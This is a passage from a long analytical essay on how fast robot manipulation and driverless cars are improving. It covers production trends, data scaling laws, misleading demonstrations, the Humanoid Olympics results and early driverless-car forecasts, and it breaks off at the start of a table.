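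A hundredfold gain takes 6.6 doublings, which is about 11 years at 20 months per doubling and a little over two years at four months. Driving needs gains of that size. A car that averages five hours between disengagements has an 82% chance of finishing a one-hour trip without one. It would have to average 500 hours to raise that chance to 99.8%.

A field that is far behind can still improve quickly. AI models that operate a computer through its screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, but their horizons grew at a similar rate. This was the only field METR studied with such short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether other lagging fields would catch up or stagnate. METR's results therefore don't show how fast robotic manipulation is improving. METR used scores from RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, but still wanted its task-by-task results.

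### Production

Counting robots is easier than measuring their abilities. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots of each type manufacturers built in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Type | Built in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
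| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 29% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 22% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |

Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend, partly because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since few humanoids can do useful work yet. Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more because customers buy those robots for inspection, security and surveillance. They still count the humanoid figures as some evidence, because humanoid output has grown faster than that of many products at a similar stage, and manufacturers have barely begun to automate their production lines.

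If the humanoid trend continued, manufacturers would build about 75 million in 2031. That takes 12 more doublings, so small changes in the doubling time have large effects. With a doubling time of nine months, the 2031 figure would be about four million, and with a year it would be one million. (Their 2031 figures for other robots don't follow from the doubling times in the table. Quadrupeds, for instance, would reach about 12 million rather than the 24 million they give.)

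Production also has an identifiable ceiling, whereas early data on most S-curves don't reveal one. Humanoids need reducers, precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid uses six, so current supply would support at most 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry bought any. At six months per doubling, humanoid production would reach that limit in two and a half years. But suppliers' plans imply at least four times as many reducers by 2030, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could bring a 10- to 30-fold increase. For 75 million humanoids, supply would have to grow 150-fold.

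To estimate how fast factories could respond to a sudden surge, they looked at wartime production. US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. From such cases, and allowing for the time it takes to build factories, they judged that a surge at the end of 2027 could clearly raise humanoid output to 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly to 5–10 million. The six-month trend would give about 33 million by then.

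None of this measures what the robots can do. Production of humanoid robots could keep quadrupling every year for a while with little improvement in manipulation, as long as laboratories and marketing departments kept buying them. Selling tens of millions a year would require customers who have work for the robots to do.

### Prices

The evidence on prices is much thinner. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese manufacturers sell quadrupeds for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics, with the cheapest at about $1,600. But this compares different companies' machines rather than one kind of machine over time, and a small entry-level robot may not do the same job as an industrial one. A proper price series would hold payload, battery life and reliability constant, and there doesn't seem to be one for humanoids or their main components.

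Brooks expects mechanical hardware to improve much less than electronics. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, he says that machines doing physical work can't keep shrinking as digital devices did, because they have to move real loads. He thinks today's machines are at most about four times as large as they need to be, so prices might eventually fall by a factor of four, which is only two halvings.

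His argument assumes that price depends on size, but makers can also cut prices by building more machines, accepting lower margins or finding cheaper suppliers. Solar modules became cheaper for decades without shrinking. Denain and Rivière think similar competition has begun in reducers, where Chinese suppliers accept lower margins and invest aggressively. This competition is a good reason to expect lower prices, but it doesn't show that they will halve at regular intervals.

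### Learning from more data

Most of the recent progress in manipulation comes from robots that learn from examples. Researchers usually describe the benefit of more examples with a power law,

error = (A/D)^α + E

where D is the amount of data, A and E are constants, and α determines how much extra data help. If E is zero, halving the error always takes 2^(1/α) times as much data.

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for experiments that varied the amount of data, model size or computing power. They fitted a power law to each experiment, with error proportional to the amount of the resource raised to the power −α. The median α for data was 0.217, so halving the error took about 24 times as much data. Halving it by increasing the other resources took a model about 56 times as large or about 736 times as much computing power, though the computing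 figure comes from a single paper.

With extra data, robots improved much faster on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones. The average α was 0.389 for tasks in the training data and 0.155 for tasks outside it, which means each halving took about 6 and 87 times as much data, respectively. A general-purpose robot most needs to generalise to unfamiliar tasks, where extra data helped least.

The highest success rate in each experiment averaged 67%. At the median α, cutting the error from 33% to 1% would take about ten million times as much data. Excluding the experiments that fitted the formula poorly raises the median α to 0.256 and lowers the requirement to about 850,000 times as much data. Neither figure is a usable forecast, because the typical experiment covered only a tenfold range of data.

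The support for the power law is also weaker than it looks. The power law explained a median of 93% of the variation in error, compared with 60% for a straight line, but it has three adjustable constants and the line has two. Some experiments had only three data points, which a curve with three constants can often match exactly. Sartor and Thompson also concentrated on values of α between 0 and 1, which left out 13% of the experiments, including any in which more data made the robot worse.

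Even if error follows a perfect power law in data, progress over time is exponential only if the data grow exponentially. If the data double every d years, the error halves every d/α years. But if developers add the same amount of data every year, each halving takes far longer than the last. The table shows a hypothetical robot with a 40% error rate, an α of 0.217 and no minimum error. In the last column, developers add as much data each year as they had at the start.

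| Year | Error if data double every year | Error if data grow by a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 19% | 27% |
| 10 | 9% | 24% |
| 20 | 2% | 21% |

Some newer results imply slower progress still. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands, then on a small number of robot demonstrations. The error in predicting hand movements followed

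L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln D

Under this rule, each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same absolute amount, so exponential growth in data gives only linear progress. Zheng and colleagues define D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give an impossible negative error above about 3,000 hours. The formula gives sensible values if D counts thousands of hours. Even then, the error would reach zero at about three million hours, so the rule must fail before that.

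The robots' average score on five tasks, which included sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe, rose from 0.30 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is completion. Zheng and colleagues saw no evidence of diminishing returns. Each doubling of the hours did add about 0.09 on average, but the gain per hour fell, since the first doubling took 1,000 extra hours and the next would take 20,000. The robots had also trained on demonstrations of all five tasks, so the scores don't measure performance on unfamiliar ones.

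*HumanScale* (2026) reports the same kind of rule for human video between 100 and 5,000 hours, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. It also measures prediction error, which may not track success. Zheng and colleagues found that it did, but *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that it didn't always, and counted successes instead.

Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to put a peg into a hole and varied the clearance. Halving the failure rate took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations with 10 mm of clearance, and about 38 times as many with 4 mm. They estimated that no amount of data would let this system work with less than about 2.4 mm, and that the data requirement grows faster than exponentially as the clearance approaches that limit. Better equipment, such as a camera on the robot's wrist, lowered the limit. Better hardware may therefore restart progress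 when more data stops helping, but a curve that relates performance only to the amount of data can't be used to predict when that will happen.

Developers have plenty of room to increase computing power. The largest manipulation models use about 1% as much as leading AI models in other fields, according to an Epoch AI finding cited in multipliercg's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*. But at Sartor and Thompson's median, a hundredfold increase in computing power would reduce the error by only 38%, so most of the argument is about data.

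### The dispute over robot data

Generalist AI declared in a November 2025 blog post, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, that robotics was "no longer limited by data". The company had 270,000 hours of real manipulation data and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. By comparison, *OpenWAM* (2026) lists about 1,900 hours for Open X-Embodiment and 3,000 for AgiBot World Beta, two large public collections. Generalist AI also reported that its models' errors followed a power law, although *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, points out that nobody has peer-reviewed the result.

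A large collection can still grow linearly. At a constant 10,000 hours a week, 270,000 hours would double in 27 weeks, but the next doubling would take 54 weeks and the one after that 108. For exponential growth, the weekly rate has to keep doubling too. Generalist AI said that its rate was accelerating and later reported half a million hours, but it could have reached that total in 23 weeks without any acceleration.

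The roboticist Ken Goldberg thinks that robots have nowhere near enough data. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) compares robot data with the text and images used to train today's large AI models. In a talk abstract published by NYU, he explains that those words and images, converted into time, amount to about 100,000 years of data. Starting from half a million hours of robot data, or 57 years, closing the gap would take nearly 1,700 years at 10,000 hours a week, but 11 years if the collection doubled every year. The size of the gap therefore matters much less than whether the data grow exponentially. The comparison is loose, because nobody knows how many hours of handling objects are worth an hour of reading.

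Teleoperation is hard to scale, since each robot can record at most 24 hours a day and needs an operator throughout. The founders of the start-up Safe Robotics argue in SoTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed* that robotics also lacks software's feedback loop. AI models help to write the code for their successors, but a better robot doesn't design the next one. They concede one exception, which is that a fleet of robots can collect data for training the next model. (They are building such a fleet for other developers to use.)

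Goldberg's own proposal relies on that exception. He wants companies to use conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then collect data while they work. If all 16,000 humanoids built in 2025 worked eight hours a day, they would record about 47 million hours a year, more than 90 times Generalist AI's half a million hours. Exponential growth in production could then lead to exponential growth in data. But most of those humanoids have no such work to do, and a robot that repeats one job all day adds little variety. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that generalisation improved as a power law in the number of different objects and environments. When the objects and environments stayed the same, adding demonstrations brought no clear power-law gain.

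Video of people working can be collected without robots, which are in short supply. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced that it had trained a model on more than a million hours of first-person human video, and that performance improved smoothly with every added hour. Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the scores on 14 tasks after further training on robot data.

| Hours of human video | Average score |
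|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1 million | 53% |

A thousandfold increase in video reduced the shortfall from a perfect score from 80 points to 47. At that rate, halving the shortfall would take about 8,000 times as much video. The average also hides sudden changes. The robot never succeeded at turning a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million. Dyna chose and scored the tests itself and hasn't released the model. However, 27 of the 39 tasks in a separate test come from a public dataset, so outsiders could repeat part of the work.

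The supply of human video could grow quickly, because the parts for a head-mounted recorder can cost less than $200. But the video's usefulness may depend on what else is in the training data. In *UniWAM* (2026), adding human video made robots perform worse when there was little data of either kind, and it began to help only at about 1,000 hours.

Video also doesn't record touch. Brooks predicted in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that spending on training would not make today's humanoids dexterous. Fortune (2025), describing the role of touch in his argument, notes that a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* mentions robot hands with 17 and 94 tactile sensors. If touch is essential, more video won't replace it. But the robots in Zheng and colleagues' experiments sensed objects only with cameras and often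 still separated a single card from a deck, so robots can do more with cameras than the difference in receptors suggests.

Simulation is the only source of data that grows directly with computing power, but its weakness is accuracy. Topic Queue describes a comparison of three physics simulators with real measurements. None of the simulators was accurate across all 14 groups of tasks, and the largest errors came in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solid objects, all of which robots have to handle.

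### The missing measure

Researchers would need to repeat the same public test of unfamiliar tasks for years to find out whether manipulation is improving exponentially. Sartor and Thompson found no standard benchmark for comparing results across studies. Companies choose their own tasks and often change the tests when they introduce a new model.

Combining scores from separate papers can produce a false trend, because the testing procedure can affect a score more than the model does. Topic Queue reports that one model for planning robot actions scored 14% under one procedure its developers had published and 84% under another. If someone plotted the first score in 2025 and the second in 2026, the chart would show a sixfold improvement even though the model was the same.

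A useful test would keep its objects and tasks secret until the day of the test and set the same rules for human help every year. It would record speed and partial progress as well as success, since a pass/fail score can stay near zero while a robot improves. It would also need many trials. Zheng and colleagues ran about 20 trials for most tasks, which gives a standard error of 11 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%.

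How soon the results would be informative depends on how quickly manipulation horizons double. Three years of testing would cover nine doublings if they doubled every four months, but five doublings would take more than eight years if they doubled every 20 months, as Tesla's did.

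## Why do robot demonstrations mislead observers?

There is no standard test of robot manipulation, so most people judge robots by videos and public events. They tend to rank a robot's feats by how hard they would be for a person, which is a poor guide to how hard they are for the robot. They also tend to assume that if a robot has done something once, it can do it again elsewhere without help.

Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, including himself, are bad at judging what is impressive in robotics. He said robots can do acrobatics that are very difficult for a person, yet picking up a Coke can is very difficult for a robot.

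### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. He explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, in terms of evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large, highly refined parts of the human brain do this work. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it slowly and with effort. They then misjudge how hard a task is because they go by how much effort it takes them.

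Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) similarly argues that people can't say exactly how they wipe a pan with a sponge, so programmers can't write it into a program and nobody posts instructions for it online. Language models miss it because they learn mostly from what people have written. On this view, the paradox comes from a shortage of data and should fade for any skill that developers record in enough detail. The company sells models built on that idea, but it also has some evidence for it. Its robots achieved a 52% success rate on household challenges using a model that had learned from a large and varied collection of robot data before it trained on those tasks. A standard vision-language model without that earlier training never succeeded.

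It is doubtful that the paradox is a law. People illustrate it with chess and socks because the contrast is surprising. They leave out tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as sorting a short list of numbers, and tasks that are hard for both, such as rebuilding a car engine. Striking examples can't show that tasks tend to be harder for machines when they are easier for people. Showing that would require choosing a list of tasks without knowing how machines did on them, rating each task's difficulty for both, and finding a negative correlation.

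The evolutionary explanation also poorly predicts which physical skills are harder for robots. Mobility was one of Moravec's examples, and animals ran long before anyone used a hammer, so running should be harder for a robot than hammering. Yet Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that humanoids at the Beijing games in August broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails. Sprinting on a flat track is only a small part of mobility, but the result is still the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

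### Running and handling objects

A better predictor of a task's difficulty is how much the world changes in response to the robot. Dancing is relatively simple, the robotics executive Brian Machado told Understanding AI, because "the floor doesn't do anything." A dancing robot mostly has to predict the movement of its own body, which engineers have measured. A robot that picks something up has to predict the object as well, and a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all behave differently in a gripper. Fung (2026), in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, draws the same contrast between running and handling laundry. A running track is predictable, but when a robot lifts one corner of a T-shirt, the rest of the shirt moves too.

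This difference also affects how robots can practise. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* notes that a simulated robot can practise thousands of times faster than a person can in the physical world. Simulators model impacts and soft materials inaccurately, but this matters less when a robot only has to move itself around. According to Epoch AI, navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably than manipulation skills, and navigation also tolerates larger errors. A robot that is 10 cm off course can still cross a room, but it would miss a glass it was reaching for.

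Impressive movement can therefore improve quickly while useful work lags behind. At China's televised Spring Festival Gala in 2025, robots walked stiffly across the stage waving handkerchiefs. A year later, robots from the Chinese company Unitree did spins and backflips without remote control. The hardware and training had improved, but this reveals little about whether the same robots could pack a box. Even record-breaking robot runners may lack part of the skill of running. The Straits Times' *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) reports that the sprinters in Beijing had trouble braking and slammed into a thick mat a few metres past the finish.

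### What a video leaves out

In October 2024, several of Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at the launch of its Cybercab. Elon Musk told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video", which was true. But according to Understanding AI, people were apparently controlling the robots remotely because Tesla's software couldn't tend a bar, even though its hardware could. A live event rules out video editing but not remote control. Robots in competitions may be remotely controlled too. Open Magazine's *The Robot Olympics* (2026) reports that people controlled most of the robots at the 2025 Beijing games. In 2026, only a little over 40% of the events required full autonomy, according to Huawei, a technology partner of the games.

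Selection is harder to detect, because a company can film until the robot succeeds. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Even a robot that succeeds only 10% of the time has an 88% chance in 20 attempts. Physical Intelligence published its 52% average alongside its videos, a figure viewers could not have guessed from the videos alone, and said that the robots were often inconsistent.

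Companies also speed up their footage. Epoch AI tried to time a SkildAI robot putting earphones in their case, but SkildAI had sped up the video by varying amounts, so Epoch could only estimate that the robot was at least three times slower than a person. Clips of robots tidying bedrooms often run at up to ten times normal speed.

Viewers also rarely learn which objects the robot trained on. Physical Intelligence's robot can unlock a door and a lockbox with a key. Epoch AI noticed that it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. Developers may adapt the objects or leave out the hard parts. In a demonstration from the University of California, Berkeley, a robot positions planks for an IKEA shelf, but a person drives all the screws and the last plank has specially made handles. Optimus has been shown dropping a bag of rubbish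 into an outdoor bin, but not taking the bag out of an indoor bin, tying it or carrying it anywhere.

### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025, roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a more informative kind of demonstration in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. He had been disappointed to see robots playing sports in Beijing because he thought people wanted robots to do their chores. He set 15 tasks, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five groups (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs), and filmed himself doing them. Entrants had to submit an uncut video at normal speed of a general-purpose robot working autonomously, and the robot could take up to ten times as long as he had. The rules still allowed repeated attempts and training on the exact objects in the video.

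Holson's list was also a forecast of when robots would manage each task. Developers usually teleoperated a robot through a short activity hundreds of times, then trained a neural network to imitate the recordings. Holson thought robots trained this way were accurate to about 1–3 cm, had no sense of touch and could do little with their fingers beyond opening and closing them, and he chose tasks that seemed to need more than that. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he recalls expecting robots to complete some bronze tasks within a month or two, silver and gold in the following six months, and the hardest after a year or 18 months. In his original post, however, he estimated that one gold task, hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, was 3–10 years away.

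On 22 December 2025, about three and a half months after the challenge, Physical Intelligence announced results on 11 tasks. Its robots had gone through a self-closing pull door, turned a sock inside out, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan, among other things. The company counted only 10 as successes because it had used a tool to peel the orange, which the rules forbade. Some reports therefore say 10 and others 11. Other groups had opened a door with a round knob and rolled a pair of matched socks. That left three tasks: a self-closing push door, the dress shirt and peeling an orange by hand. Holson wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that robots had completed nearly all the tasks about 15 months sooner than he expected. He also left open the strict version of the key task, because Physical Intelligence's robot had picked the key up from a table instead of receiving it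 in its gripper.

Holson had assumed that robots needed force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots had none, but cameras on their wrists let them judge force by how the rubber fingers, the knife and the bread bent. Holson was wrong because he saw a barrier to progress where there was none, not because he extended a straight line. The engineers whom Clauser described in 1967 had also seen a barrier ahead.

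The same results also show that the robots were far from useful. They took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks and failed nearly half the time. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and the robot can simply start again, a finished job takes about 8 to 19 times as long as it would take a person. In practice, the robot can't always start again, because some failures spoil the sandwich. Average progress through a task was 72%, counting each success as 100%, so the failed attempts got about 40% of the way on average. Each task also needed its own training data, under nine hours for most. For the sock, the developers recorded 176 successful examples over about eight hours.

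Holson's contest rewards the first success, so its dates measure when a capability first appears. By that measure, progress was faster than a specialist had expected. A household would care about how often the robots fail and how long they take, and the robots did badly on both. Holson cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six, but warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. He thought each step towards generalisation took about ten times as much data. By that estimate, two steps would raise the data needed for the sock task from eight hours to 800.

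The contest was still better evidence than most demonstrations, because someone outside the company had chosen the tasks in advance. Physical Intelligence also said that the work consisted mostly of collecting data and was not a focused research project.

In January 2026, Holson set 15 harder tasks, including catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, putting a cover on a duvet and turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it. Commenters had complained that robots in the cleaning videos waved a sponge around without cleaning much, so one new task required leaving no ketchup on a counter. Holson also dropped the rule about normal speed, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to follow it. Around the start of September, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the new tasks.

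That is weak evidence of a slowdown. Holson had deliberately made the tasks harder, and several of the new ones need fast movements, which no task on the first list required. The lack of entries may also mean that companies were working on something else. A robot may also have completed at least one of the three tasks left from the first round. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled an orange by hand. BestHub's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives its time as 1 minute 47 seconds, against 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence's robot with a tool. Both are enthusiastic accounts of the company's own results.

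### Epoch AI's assessment

A contest with medals draws attention to whatever is newest. In February 2026, Epoch AI took a broader view, assessing how well autonomous robots could do 14 tasks and placing each task at one of five stages. For each task, it considered the best available robot of any shape.

| Stage | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
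| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills work under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Most skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
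| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Picking varied items in a warehouse; manoeuvring underwater |

Three of the four deployed tasks mainly involve moving from place to place. The exception is warehouse picking, which roboticists told Epoch AI was more than 99% reliable. Companies can arrange a warehouse, unlike a home, to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm, for example, works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Among the household tasks, only folding and tidying had good evidence of generalisation. In one case, a Physical Intelligence robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

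Epoch AI thinks that speed is not the main obstacle, since robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people but can work 20 hours a day. The longer hours make up for slowness only in the faster robots. In 20 hours, a robot at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of human work, but one at a tenth of human speed does only two. Slowness matters less in a home, where the robot can work while its owner is out.

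The table also can't show what share of human work robots can do, because Epoch AI chose tasks with enough demonstrations or deployments to assess, which leaves out jobs that no robot has attempted. Epoch AI also inferred some of the ratings. For example, it rated the underwater vehicles as highly reliable based on years of commercial use, because no one has published official reliability figures for them.

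Later evidence from 2026 suggests progress within these stages more than a change in the overall pattern. In April, *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* reported a result from Generalist AI that would bring several handling tasks closer to deployment if it held up outside the company's own tests. In May, a journalist from Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot working in a pharmaceutical warehouse. It took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, although Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. This was a real deployment, but the robot generalised very little and needed about five minutes of training for every new product. Fung wrote after the August games that no robot could yet reliably handle the whole laundry process, from carrying the basket to ironing.

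### Learning from one demonstration

If robots could learn a task from a single example, they would no longer need hours of recordings for every new chore. Two companies announced something close to this in August 2026.

Generalist AI's model GEN-1.5 has a 30-second context window, the stretch of recent input that it can use. Someone records a 3–12 second example of the task and puts it in the window, and the robot attempts the task without further training. News reports compared this to watching a person do something once, but the model usually gets more information than that. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* explains that an example contains sensor data and a record of the movements, captured with a pair of handheld grippers or from the robot itself. The company also showed some cases that used only a person's bare hands.

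eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* gives the average success rate on ten simple tasks as 59% after one example, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data. Five minutes is about a hundredth of the data that Physical Intelligence collected for the sock. But turning a sock inside out is much harder than a simple task that lasts a few seconds, so the comparison exaggerates the saving.

How new the tasks were also matters. A robot that has already learned to grasp and place thousands of objects may need the example only to learn which object goes where. Learning an unfamiliar movement from one example would be a much greater advance. Skild AI, the other company, argues that developers should test whether robots can learn skills outside their training data and whether they can combine skills over a long task.

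Skild AI says its model S1 can learn tasks of up to ten minutes from one video. Ten minutes is long for the field, but DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* (2026) points out that the evidence consists of four curated demonstrations, and that there is no paper and no way for outsiders to try the model. According to The Rundown AI, S1 still did better when it learned from a larger set of demonstrations than from a single video.

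Both announcements suggest that teaching a robot is getting easier, but neither shows that robots can cope with unfamiliar objects in general. Pete Florence, Generalist AI's chief executive, told Understanding AI that his company had basically solved changes of background. However, he said a robot that had learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip might still struggle with a backpack that has buckles.

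### Judging a demonstration

At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, several roboticists told Understanding AI that the most impressive demonstration was a Generalist AI robot that put a phone into its box and took it out again. The task is difficult for current robots, but the roboticists were most impressed by how little preparation it had needed. The company said it had prepared for only a handful of days and hadn't trained the robot in the exhibition hall, whereas many earlier demonstrations would fail if the lighting changed.

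Long uncut runs also give viewers a chance to see mistakes. Roberts argues in *Beyond Spectacle* that the hardest part of a complex task is noticing that something has gone wrong and recovering, and a short clip may end before anything goes wrong. Figure, an American robotics company, released an uncut hour of a humanoid sorting packages. The robot was about four times slower than an average worker and sometimes struggled, but it recovered without long interruptions, and the company claimed 95% accuracy. The video is good evidence of endurance, but it included only a few types of package, so it is weak evidence that the robot can generalise.

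A success rate means little without the number of trials. If a robot succeeds n times in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. Twenty straight successes could come from a robot that fails about one time in seven. Showing that a robot fails no more than 1% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row, and showing 0.1% takes about 3,000. The trials also have to resemble the intended use, because a robot that succeeds 3,000 times with one sock may still fail often with others.

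A company can report a success rate close to 100% if it counts attempts rescued by humans as successes, so observers also need to know how often humans intervened. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but acknowledges that many unusual situations required teleoperation. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence reported on robots doing commercial laundry and order packing, and tracked remote interventions along with success rates and items packed per hour.

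The intervention rate largely determines how much labour a robot saves. If a robot needs one minute of help in every ten, a remote operator can look after ten robots at most, and fewer in practice because some will need help at the same time. If it needs one minute in every hundred, the limit rises to a hundred robots. A one-minute video would probably show no difference between the two.

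## Why was the pace of driverless cars misjudged in both directions?

In 2004, two economists used driving in traffic as an example of work that computers would struggle to do. They didn't foresee how much software could learn from examples, and three years later cars were driving themselves in traffic. In 2015 and 2016, executives saw cars that drove well nearly all the time, concluded that they were nearly ready, and expected them to be commonplace within about five years. A decade later, driverless cars account for roughly one in every 10,000 miles that Americans travel by car.

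### The left turn

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked which jobs computers would take over and which people would keep. One of their examples of human work was a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver sees and hears many things, including cars, traffic lights, shop fronts and a traffic policeman, and has to judge which of them matter. Levy and Murnane thought computers could replace people in jobs whose rules someone could write down, and they found it hard to imagine such rules for this turn.

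Levy and Murnane gave no date and wrote only that putting the knowledge needed for driving into software was enormously difficult "at present", which was true. The passage became famous as a failed forecast after Google announced in 2010 that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down all the rules, but engineers turned out not to need them.

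Cars had also driven themselves long before 2004. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns about a car that steered itself along a freeway outside Munich. Few people outside the field noticed for the next 20 years.

### The DARPA contests

In March 2004, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest over a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles set off. Sandstorm, a converted Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, got furthest, but after 7.4 miles it slid partly off a hairpin bend and got stuck. In October 2005, DARPA held a second race over 132 miles, and five vehicles finished. All but one of the 23 starters went further than Sandstorm had in 2004. Stanford's entry, a Volkswagen called Stanley, won in just under seven hours.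 An upgraded Sandstorm came second, 11 minutes behind.

Much of Stanley's advantage came from machine learning. Five laser scanners on its roof measured the ground ahead, and software combined successive scans into a map. When the car pitched on a bump, an error of less than half a degree in its estimated tilt could make flat ground look like an obstacle. At first the software labelled about 12% of drivable ground as blocked. The Stanford team rewrote it to treat each measurement as uncertain. They then tuned it on recordings of a person driving, counting any ground the wheels had crossed as drivable. This cut the share of drivable ground labelled as blocked to about 0.002%.

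The lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which limited the car to about 25 miles an hour. To extend that range, the software used camera images. It learned the colour of the ground that the lasers had just found to be flat, then searched for the same colour up to about 70 metres ahead. It kept relearning as the surface changed, so nobody had to write a rule for what a desert track looks like.

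The teams also had 19 more months for testing, and the task was still narrow. DARPA supplied the route as a dense list of GPS points with speed limits, and there was no oncoming traffic. But the result shows how misleading a count of finishers can be. A vehicle needs to average about 190 miles between failures to have an even chance of completing 132. If Sandstorm averaged 7.4 miles in 2004, it needed a 26-fold improvement, or nearly five doublings, and observers would have seen no finishers for most of that climb. (One run is a poor basis for an average, so the 26 is only a rough guide.)

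DARPA moved its third contest, in November 2007, to a disused air base in California and added traffic. The vehicles had to obey traffic rules while driving among one another and cars with human drivers. In the qualifying rounds they had to turn left across oncoming traffic, the manoeuvre Levy and Murnane had chosen as their example. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course, though it had no pedestrians or traffic lights.

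### The forecasts of 2015 and 2016

After such quick progress, it was natural to expect more. Understanding AI collects three statements from the period. In 2015, Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said that his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he didn't get one. In 2016, Ford announced it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. The same year, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that owning a car would "go the way of the DVD" by 2025, and that autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years.

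Urmson's deadline, which he had stated as a goal rather than a forecast, fell in late 2019. His old project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public a year later. That was close to his date, but the service covered only part of the Phoenix area, and a teenager almost anywhere else would still have needed a licence.

Ford's and Lyft's predictions were much further off. Ford never produced the car, and in 2022 it closed Argo AI, the company it had financed to develop the software. Lyft sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021, the year it had expected autonomous cars to take over. According to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, 92% of American households still have at least one car.

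All three had something to sell or people to recruit, which is one reason to discount what they said. But an honest observer could have been just as wrong, for a technical reason.

### From 99% to one crash in 300,000 miles

A driverless car becomes impressive long before it becomes safe. In the United States in 2022, about one vehicle was in a police-reported crash for every 300,000 miles driven (3.3 per million miles), according to national figures quoted by Waymo. The table shows how far a car is from that level, assuming that it fails at a constant rate and that every failure counts as a crash.

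| Success per mile | Miles between failures | Chance of a faultless 10-mile ride | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
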